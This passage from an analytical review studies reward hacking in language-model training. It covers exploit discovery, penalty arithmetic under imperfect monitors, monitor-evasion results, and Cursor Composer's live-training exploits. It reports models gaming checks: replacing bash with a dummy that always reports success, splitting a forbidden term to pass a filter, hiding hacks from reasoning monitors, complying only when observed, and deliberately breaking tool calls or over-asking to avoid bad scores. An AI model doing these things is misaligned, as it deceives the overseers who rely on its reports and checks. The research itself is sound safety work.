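The trained model is far better than the model it started from with one attempt per problem, but slightly worse with 256. On the training problems, its score with 256 attempts fell steadily as training went on. The choice of training algorithm made little difference, since models trained with six different algorithms all solved between 65.5 and 67.7 percent of those problems within 256 attempts. The trained models also solved few problems that the original models could not. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one trained model solved 19, and its original solved those 19 and four others. In a sample of programming problems, the original model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model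 solved.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the reason is the number of things a language model could write. An agent in a board or video game chooses among relatively few moves, so it can learn from scratch. A language model builds its answer word by word from a huge vocabulary, and almost any random departure from its habits produces nonsense, which gets no reward. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, makes the reward possible to find by steering attempts towards sensible answers, but it also keeps them close to what the model already writes. This probably accounts for much of the difference between OpenAI's result and EleutherAI's. A hide-and-seek agent that moves at random will eventually bump into a box, but random variation in a coding model's output is very unlikely to produce a program that swaps its checker's inputs.

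However, their result is weaker evidence about exploits than about solutions. Each step used 128 problems with 8 answers each, so 450 steps made 460,800 attempts. Spread over 2,000 training problems, that is about 230 attempts per problem, slightly fewer than the 256 in the test. Training therefore had little chance of finding a solution to a particular problem that the test would have missed. But if all the problems shared a flawed checker, training would have had 460,800 chances to find the flaw. A model's failure to produce an exploit in a few hundred trial attempts is therefore weak evidence that a training run will not find one.

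*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also disputes the conclusion about solutions, arguing that this kind of training does encourage sound reasoning. A model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number through faulty steps, which would inflate the original model's score at large k. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by reading answers to the hardest problems in one collection. The original model solved 25 of them and produced at least one valid derivation for 24. They found the same pattern on programming problems with many tests, where guessing is close to impossible.

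*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) posed a more direct challenge by showing a model learning something it had never managed in testing. The researchers turned an old robot-sorting puzzle game into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing scoring made no progress, because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and switched back to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

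At 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps came to about 346,000 attempts, a small fraction of R1-Zero's run. A developer who inspected the model during this period would have seen the behavior very rarely, with little sign that it was spreading. If an exploit followed the same course, it could be rare halfway through a run and still become common by the end.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest how to reconcile the two sides. They built small models from scratch, so they knew all of the training data, and pretrained them on arithmetic problems of two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range raised the success rate at one attempt but not at 128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally,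 raised the success rate at 128 attempts both on those problems and on problems of up to 20 operations. Problems of 17 to 20 operations were too hard for training on them to bring the same gains. Reinforcement learning therefore added ability only at what they call the "edge of competence". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also holds that a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks, can extend a model's abilities beyond its starting point.

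In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining text consisted of simple problems in an unfamiliar context, then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems of all lengths in that context. The models did not learn to solve the problems when this share was zero or 0.1 percent, but at 1 percent they learned to solve even the longest. Although the exact threshold probably doesn't apply to large models, the experiment shows that a small amount of prior knowledge can determine whether reinforcement learning works.

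### Models that know the exploits in advance

Large language models may already have such knowledge of exploits, because people write about ways to cheat tests and scoring programs. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested how training on such writing affects models. Their programming tasks had three exploits, one of which was to end the program early with a code that signals success. The original models never used the exploits when the prompt did not describe them. After training on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits, the models did use them, but very rarely.

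This was enough for reinforcement learning to work on. When the prompt did not describe the exploits, two open Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, reliably learned to hack in both runs of each, but two GPT-OSS models did not. When the models were given a description of the exploits and told not to use them, all four learned to hack under most training settings. Golechha and colleagues also compared six wordings of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model. Hacking appeared every time, soonest when the model was asked to hack and latest when it was forbidden to.

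Some models find exploits without the help of documents or descriptions. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open models, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, in a wide range of flawed programming environments. They never told the models that the flaws existed, and both found their first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS of the same size had failed to learn hacking from the invented documents, so the environment evidently matters as well as the model. Yudelson and Ivanov used a more varied set of exploits and a curriculum to encourage exploration, and either might explain the difference.

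A model that reasons before it acts can do part of the search inside a single attempt. In most of its hacking attempts, GPT-OSS first reasoned about how to solve the problem, then wrote that it could cheat, and then reasoned at length about how to do it. A model can discard a dozen bad ideas this way and submit only the best. Raising p, the chance of an exploit per attempt, helps discovery as much as adding attempts. If reasoning raised p from one in ten million to one in a thousand, the chance of finding the exploit in 13,824 attempts would rise from 0.14 percent to nearly 100 percent.

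Reasoning can also lead to exploits that the designers did not think of. In one environment, Yudelson and Ivanov included many tests that the model could neither overwrite nor answer with special cases, and expected it to need a different workaround for each problem. GPT-OSS instead replaced bash, the program that ran the commands, with a dummy that always reported success, and the same trick then worked on every problem. To get past a filter that searched its code for a forbidden term, Kimi wrote the term in two halves and joined them.

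Yet neither model searched thoroughly. Kimi never found an exploit in an environment called SWE-Fixer. In unfamiliar environments, the trained models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the file containing the reward function but rarely looked at it, though they exploited it successfully when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight penalty on the length of attempts may have discouraged exploration, or that the models had learned a set of tricks instead of a general tendency to search for more.

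They also relay a report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover hacks without documents or prompts describing them. But *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Opus-class model, one of Anthropic's larger ones, did learn to hack when trained at scale on 80 environments that Anthropic knew were hackable.

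## Penalties in place of costs: training under imperfect monitors

A developer who expects a training run to turn up exploits can reduce the reward for any attempt that a monitor flags. For a policy, this penalty is the closest substitute for the risk of prison. But the risk of prison can deter a burglar who has never been caught, while a penalty changes a policy only after the policy has produced an exploit and the monitor has caught it. The rewards from all the exploits the monitor missed then counteract the penalty.

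### The price that makes an exploit unprofitable

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the monitor flags an exploit when the policy uses it. An unnoticed exploit earns a reward C. A detected one earns nothing and costs a penalty F as well. Honest attempts at the same task earn H on average. The exploit escapes notice with probability 1 − d, so training favors it over honest work when

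(1 − d)C − dF > H

Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even detection probability:

d = (C − H) ÷ (C + F)

If the monitor catches a smaller share of exploits than this, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. The table uses C = 1 and compares an easy task, where honest attempts average 0.9, a hard task, where they average 0.1, and an impossible task, where they always score 0.

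| Task | Honest reward (H) | Break-even d, no penalty (F = 0) | Break-even d, F = 1 | Break-even d, F = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Hard | 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| Impossible | 0 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

If the penalty is as large as the reward, a monitor that catches one exploit in ten is enough to deter exploits on the easy task. On the hard task, with the same monitor, an exploit still earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.1 for honest work. On an impossible task, which also comes up in the Hugging Face case, honest work earns nothing, so only the penalty can deter the policy from exploiting.

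The last column shows why heavy penalties are appealing. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from the economist Gary Becker's theory of enforcement, in which a large enough sanction makes up for rare inspection. This has limits with people, who can't pay more than they own and can refuse a job whose penalties might ruin them. An AI developer, however, writes the penalty into the reward and can choose its scale. On the impossible task, a monitor that catches one exploit in a hundred would need a penalty of just over 99.

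A penalty that large can make honest work score worse than an empty answer if the monitor sometimes flags honest work. Suppose F is 9 and the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, which then lose their reward and receive the penalty. Honest work on the hard task averages 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 9, or about −0.36. An empty answer that the monitor never flags scores 0, so training would favor empty answers.

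The training method can also make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Under the method DeepSeek used, an exploit that is the only success among 16 attempts has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If the monitor catches it and the other 15 attempts score 0, its advantage is −√15, whether the penalty F is 1 or 1,000, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the penalty. The exploit's average advantage is then √15 × (1 − 2d), where d is the share of exploits the monitor catches. This is positive whenever d is below half, so no penalty can make up for a monitor that weak as long as the exploit is rare enough to appear alone in its group.

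A very large penalty also weakens the training signal for the task itself. In a group with three honest successes, twelve honest failures and one exploit, an honest success has an advantage 2.6 higher than an honest failure if the exploit scores 0. If the exploit scores −99, the difference shrinks to 0.04, and the policy learns almost nothing from that group about solving the problem.

In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits with large sanctions deter every type of agent only if the evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot learn in advance which attempts the developer will audit. They also find that when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden.

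### What training favors when the price is too low

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies an incentive analysis of this kind to agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase reward after penalties, reward optimization can favor a policy that treats safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the developers want. This would explain how the model in the Hugging Face intrusion could appear to understand its safety instructions and still act against them. Further training might make such a policy better at avoiding the monitor, and so less safe.

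Baum argues that separate training in good behavior may not correct this, because a model that can distinguish that training from ordinary task training can learn to follow the rules only in the former. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) develops the point by comparing a policy that always complies with one that complies only where a violation would be noticeable. Both behave the same way where violations are noticeable, but elsewhere the second collects rewards that the first forgoes. Developers can raise the penalty when they see a violation that still yields a net reward, but they cannot set a penalty to match stakes that never arise in training.

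A numerical example shows how much a policy can gain from this selective compliance. Let C and F both be 1 and let honest work earn 0.2, so that the break-even detection probability is 40 percent. If a monitor catches 60 percent of exploits at random, an exploit averages −0.2, which is worse than honest work. Now suppose the monitor still catches 60 percent overall, but catches 90 percent in two-thirds of situations and none in the remaining third. A policy that works honestly in the first kind of situation and cheats in the second averages about 0.47, more than twice what it would earn by always working honestly. A policy can learn to do this because the monitor's errors follow a pattern.

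The reward favors selective compliance, but a policy may not learn it, because as with any exploit, the policy has to produce the behavior before the reward can reinforce it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* acknowledges that a preference for simple rules would favor a policy that always complies, since that policy never has to work out whether a violation would be noticeable. However, pretrained models can often already tell when they are being tested, and a selective policy could use that ability.

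Some experiments show violations growing along with reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training on task reward made a model do more real work on a task with a limited resource, but also sharply increased its profitable, unauthorized use of that resource. On a second task, where the reward depended on the model's own reports, the reported score approached its maximum while actual repairs declined. Violations also appeared on tasks where the untrained model had shown none.

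Models sometimes reason explicitly about detection. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model that had been told not to write code considered doing so anyway because nobody would know, then realized that its actions would be visible, and complied. The prospect of detection deterred the model, as it might a person, but we can't infer from this how the model would act if it believed it was unobserved.

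Baum also argues that reward can favor motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a conclusion that suits it, even if the reasoning itself is never scored. When a model reasons before it acts, training reinforces the whole attempt, so if a violation is rewarded, the argument that led to it also becomes more likely. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, gives an example in which an agent recognizes that a statement is false and then decides that it is "not a lie". The example shows that such reasoning occurs, but not that penalties in training produced it. koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that three small models learned motivated reasoning by imitating the answers of a model that had it, in some cases from examples in which no answer broke a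 rule. A developer could therefore pass it on without using any reward.

One result limits Baum's account. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which the written specification contradicted a test. Five of them cheated to pass the test in 88 percent of episodes. When the researchers added one sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. If these models had learned to treat every rule as an obstacle, a sentence with no penalty attached should not have made such a difference. Some cheating evidently comes from unclear instructions, and developers can prevent that kind without a monitor.

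### Random errors and patterned errors

The most detailed test of penalties in training comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments where it learned to reward hack without being prompted or shown examples.

- In the coding environment, a flaw let a submitted program interfere with the function that tested it.
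- In a medical chat environment, an answer earned 1 if it agreed with a physician's and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the diagnosis that the patient had suggested.
- In a biography environment, the reward counted detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and the model learned to pad its paragraphs with invented facts.

Each training step used 16 problems with 16 attempts each, or 256 attempts. The coding and medical runs each lasted 400 steps (102,400 attempts), and the biography runs lasted 200. Wong and colleagues repeated every run ten times with the training data in a different order. A run took 8 to 12 processor-hours, so an attempt used about a third of a second of processor time, compared with 69 seconds for R1-Zero. The model wrote its answers without reasoning first, so the monitors had access only to the answers and the model's internal activity.

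Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor. A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes). A judge, which is a larger language model, rated each answer for signs of hacking. In the coding environment, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, and lost 3.0 if the monitor flagged it. Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained under the judge finished only slightly better at honest programming than the original model, and those trained under the probe finished slightly worse.

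To find out why, the researchers built artificial monitors that took the correct verdict on each answer and reversed some of them at random, so the models had no pattern of errors to learn. With 70 and 90 percent accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had equal or higher accuracy before training, and the models learned at least as much honest programming.

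With a monitor that was 90 percent accurate, honest work earned a higher average reward than exploits. An exploit earned 3.5 but lost 3.0 in the 90 percent of cases where the monitor caught it, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for compiling, earned another 3.0 the roughly 35 percent of the time it solved the problem, and lost 3.0 in the 10 percent of cases where the monitor wrongly flagged it, for an average of 1.25. The margin depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. At a success rate of 20 percent, the rate Wong and colleagues give for the model at the start, honest work would also average 0.8. On a problem the model can never solve, it would average 0.2.

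Accuracy is also a poor guide to deterrence. The judge was 86 percent accurate before training because it seldom flagged honest work, but it caught only 67 percent of hacks. At that rate, the average reward is 1.48 for an exploit and 1.45 for an honest attempt, so hacking was already about as rewarding as honest work before the policy had learned anything about the judge. The probe caught 51 percent of hacks, which made hacking much more rewarding than honest work. The 90 percent monitor therefore did better partly because it caught more hacks.

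The 70 percent monitor is better evidence that the pattern of errors matters. It caught about as many hacks as the judge but flagged honest work far more often, 30 percent of the time instead of 3.5. Those error rates implied a much stronger incentive to hack, 1.4 against 0.65, yet the monitor did no worse than the judge. The real monitors were easy to match, since the policy hacked in most runs under them, but the 70 percent monitor should still have done worse if the pattern of errors made no difference.

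A comparison of two judges supports the same conclusion. Before training, GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge were almost equal, each catching 67 percent of hacks with few false alarms, so a test at that point could not have shown which would work better. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and models trained under it ended up solving 19.4 percent of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7 percent under the Qwen judge. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict improved the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

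In the runs with probes, the policy first shifted toward hacks that the probe had failed to detect from the start. After hacking had become common, the model's activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text. With the Qwen judge, the undetected hacks tended to share presentation features unrelated to whether the code worked, and some of these features became four or five times as common as in unmonitored runs. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's errors, so no single feature explains the result.

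Adding more judges may help less than expected because their errors can overlap. Two monitors that each missed a third of hacks would together miss only a ninth if their errors were independent. But after the policy had trained against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30 to 34 percent. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the overlap.

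If a policy exploits the pattern in a monitor's errors, a developer who knows that pattern should be able to predict the result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting with 124,416 possible situations, small enough to compute the true reward exactly. An audit of the scoring program's errors, together with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of hacking a full run would produce. Developers of ordinary coding or chat models cannot list every situation, so their audits would have to rely on samples.

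### How hard to press

Wong and colleagues also varied the monitor's share of the reward. They set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct program, changed how readily the monitor flagged an answer, and in some runs made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score. The model learned the exploit despite light or infrequent penalties. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more often. When the monitor was a probe, however, the model's activations shifted further to lower the probe's score as the monitor's share of the reward grew, although this relationship was fairly weak.

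At the heaviest setting, with a double penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed. In these runs, the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and produced worthless answers that the probe did not flag. The penalties, many of them for honest work, had become about as large as the reward for a correct program, so avoiding the monitor brought more reward than learning to program. This is the empty-answer problem from the penalty arithmetic, and it occurred with a penalty only twice the size of the reward.

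One run with a very sensitive probe looked like a success because the model never started hacking. At first the probe flagged about 60 percent of the model's answers, all of them honest. Over the run, the model's activations changed until the probe flagged almost none. When Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a set of known hacks, it caught 48 percent, down from 89 percent. False alarms alone had weakened the probe, and this could not be seen from the model's answers.

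Screening, an alternative to a penalty, drops flagged attempts from training so that they push the policy in neither direction. With probes, screening stopped the shift in activations entirely, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Even with perfect labels that removed every hack, four runs in ten ended up hacking. The labels did not cover attempts that tampered with the tests but solved the problem anyway, or that tried to tamper and failed, so training kept reinforcing the tampering in those attempts, with no penalty to discourage it.

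Wong and colleagues got better results with a probe trained on the hacks from three earlier, unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, no hacking took hold and the activations did not shift. When they changed the order of the data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. A developer would have to do each run twice to get the full benefit, which is probably too expensive at production scale.

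### Raising the reward for honesty

Because the penalty condition has honest reward on one side, a developer can also discourage cheating by raising the expected reward from honest work. Wong and colleagues did this with easier problems. On their standard set, where the model initially solved 20 percent of problems, it hacked in every unmonitored run. On a set where it initially solved 49 percent, it hacked in 60 percent of runs and began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easier set to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

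Without a monitor, an exploit still earned at least as much as an honest solution on every problem, so the penalty condition alone does not explain this result. The likely reason is that an exploit has a smaller advantage when many honest attempts in its group also succeed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites a separate experiment, CATCH, in which the difficulty of earning reward and the model's initial tendency to hack also affected when hacking emerged. The remedy has an obvious drawback for developers, who train models on hard problems because the models have yet to learn them.

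Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping as another way to lower the gain from a violation. If the policy earned 0.5 for reporting that it could not do an impossible task, the break-even detection probability with F = 1 would fall from 50 to 25 percent. But on the hard task, where honest attempts average 0.1, the same credit would teach the policy to give up. The developer would need to tell hard tasks from impossible ones or keep the credit below what an honest attempt earns.

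Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements in the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more readily, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and, when the monitor was a probe, screened out flagged attempts instead of penalizing them. In medical chat, the ordinary probe had not reduced hacking. The improved probe cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking as much without lowering performance. In a test, the improved probe wrongly flagged nearly half of the honest answers. These false flags would have been ruinous with a penalty, but with screening they mainly wasted attempts.

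The medical environment also shows why a model can learn to hack even when honest success would earn a higher reward. Half of the patients' suggestions were right and half were wrong, so a model that always agreed would average a reward of 0.75. A model that ignored the suggestions and was right a quarter of the time, roughly the starting rate on those questions, would average 0.25. Being right every time would have earned 1, but the model could not do that, and it could easily agree.

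Results were more mixed in the biography environment. The improved judge eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68 percent of invented facts in the data used to set it up, but it caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged in training. A developer who relied on the 68 percent figure would have set the penalty far too low.

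Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, and that monitors do not replace careful task design. They used one small model, and they already knew the loopholes when they judged the results. A larger model might find subtler ways past a monitor, but it might also solve more problems honestly and so have less reason to hack.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

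Newer models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this text can catch shortcuts that are hidden in the final answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened when Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the reasoning itself. Google analyzed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

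Hacking did not decrease, and solution features associated with it became 26 percent more common. If hacks increased at the same rate, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. On that assumption, hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

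The penalty condition explains the direction of the change. A monitor that can read the model's reasoning is likely to detect a shortcut the model writes about, and less likely to detect one it doesn't mention. The penalty therefore lowers the average reward for mentioned shortcuts and hardly affects the reward for unmentioned ones. Unless honest work earns more than an unmentioned shortcut, training discourages the model from mentioning the shortcut but not from using it.

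A penalty designed for another purpose can have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, and their models learned to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The original models reasoned about solving problems honestly, so the penalty probably preserved that reasoning while the reward changed the actions.

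Developers therefore cannot assume that a monitor's detection probability is fixed, even if they never train against the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward gives up a chance to punish some shortcuts during training, but it preserves the reasoning as a place where a monitor can still find them.

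## Repeated attempts on live users: Cursor's Composer

In the experiments on penalties, researchers built the monitors that punished the policy. In March 2026 the software company Cursor described a training loop in which its customers' reactions supply both reward and punishment. Its coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits programs at a user's request. Cursor first trains Composer on simulated tasks, then continues training it on live use, where every attempt is a job that somebody wanted done. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the product took the name Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

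### From user reactions to a new version in five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. It then runs the new version through its test suites to check for significant regressions and, if the results are good, releases it to users. Because the cycle is short, the rewards are based on responses to the model being trained rather than an older version. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

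In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the measure of agent edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster.

Cursor does not say how many attempts each cycle includes. If a cycle used two billion tokens and each attempt averaged 100,000, the cycle would include 20,000 attempts. At nearly five cycles a day, Composer would match R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts in about eight weeks. DeepSeek paid about four cents per attempt, but Cursor's customers would have made these requests anyway. Cursor pays extra only to process the feedback and update the model, so the cost of generating attempts no longer limits how long the search can run.

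Live attempts are less useful for exploration, however. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explained that a simulated task can get 16 or 128 attempts, while a live request gets one. A strange attempt on a live request also gives a customer a bad experience, whereas in simulation it just wastes some computing time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, added that the model must already be good, because otherwise people would not use it or give it feedback. Live training therefore starts from a model that rarely does anything outlandish, so it mostly finds exploits close to ordinary behavior.

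### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor had already used live training on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

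0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so Tab does better to stay silent when p is below 25 percent. Cursor wanted this, because bad suggestions distract people. Composer learned two ways to escape a bad score that Cursor did not want.

One was to break its own tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer writes to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed the problem.

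Discarding broken calls could encourage them, even though a discarded example pushes the policy in neither direction. The likely reason is that training made the alternatives less probable. When attempts at a hard task receive negative rewards, training reduces their probability, and the probability of a broken call rises because all the probabilities add up to one. If valid attempts average a reward of −0.5 and one attempt in a hundred contains a broken call, the push toward broken calls is about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, the same as if they had received a reward of zero.

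Comparing several attempts at the same task would remove much of this pressure, because a group in which every valid attempt fails equally gives no training signal. But a live request has no such group. Developers who exclude flagged attempts from training, as Wong and colleagues did with their probes, therefore need to ensure that a discarded attempt is not better for the policy than a failed one.

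In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilize the rate of editing, which would otherwise have dropped steeply.

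Cursor does not describe the quirk or the new formula, and Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal in the interview. A badly balanced reward could have this effect. If the model gains 0.25 for an edit that the user keeps and loses 0.75 for one that the user rejects, an edit has a positive expected reward only when the user is more than 75 percent likely to keep it. A model whose edits are kept 70 percent of the time would lose 0.05 per edit on average, and could avoid the loss by always asking a question instead. A penalty of 0.1 per question would lower the threshold to 65 percent, so this model would again do better by editing, but the penalty would also discourage questions that users need.

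Both exploits resemble the empty answers that heavy penalties produced in the monitor experiments. They are also hard to detect with some measures of quality. Suppose users keep 70 of every 100 edits. If Composer replaces the 20 riskiest with questions, and users would have kept 8 of those, they now keep 62 of 80. The share of edits that persist rises from 70 to 77.5 percent, although users have received less code they want. If Cursor calculates its persistence figure as a share of the edits made, part of the 2.28 percent gain could come from greater caution. Something similar happened with Tab, whose new version had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate but made 21 percent fewer suggestions, so accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent. Fewer interruptions were part of the goal for Tab, whereas an agent like Composer has been asked to write code.

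Simulated training produced other kinds of exploits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring agents. A live request usually has no hidden answer to recover, so the weak points are in collecting feedback and converting it into reward.

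### When users approve of the wrong behavior

Users have a reason to object to broken tool calls and needless questions, because they are annoying. But many users liked the fault that OpenAI introduced in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

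The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favor agreeable answers, and users rate advice before they know how it will turn out. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

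The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Because the trial was a second measurement of users' approval, it could not reveal that approval was the wrong target.

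OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had trained this version before releasing it, so the model did not learn from users' reactions over the weekend. Cursor's schedule would have allowed about 14 updates in the three days from Thursday to Sunday, each trained on reactions to the version before it.

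### A billion runs of a fixed model

Most deployed models do not change between requests. If such a model makes an error once in a million runs, a billion runs will produce about a thousand errors. The discovery formula still gives the chance of seeing at least one error, but finding one does not change the model, so each later run is as likely to go wrong as the first.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one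 harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Someone who asks 10,000 times can benefit from a single harmful answer, but asking repeatedly does not make the model more likely to give that answer again.

Attempts build on each other only if something carries their results forward, such as updated parameters, a memory that later runs can read, or notes shared between agents. Composer's training loop carries them forward by updating the model's parameters. If an exploit initially occurs once in a million attempts and each update makes it 5 percent more likely, it will occur about once in 900 attempts after 144 updates over 30 days. Real growth would be less regular, since the reward is noisy and an exploit this rare might disappear from the data for many cycles.

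A model can also adjust to earlier results within a single session. *COBALT* (2026) tested coding models that revise their programs after receiving test results, and made some of those results deliberately wrong. The models often exploited the wrong results instead of following the task as described. Their parameters did not change, so this kind of effect ends with the session unless the system saves what happened.

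Cursor's rapid loop is unusual. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents still mostly extract user feedback from old logs and use it in later rounds of training. Exploits can also pass from one model to the next this way, but developers have more time to inspect the data before training on it.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

For a fixed model, a developer can estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a request that has produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they studied how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases.

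Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

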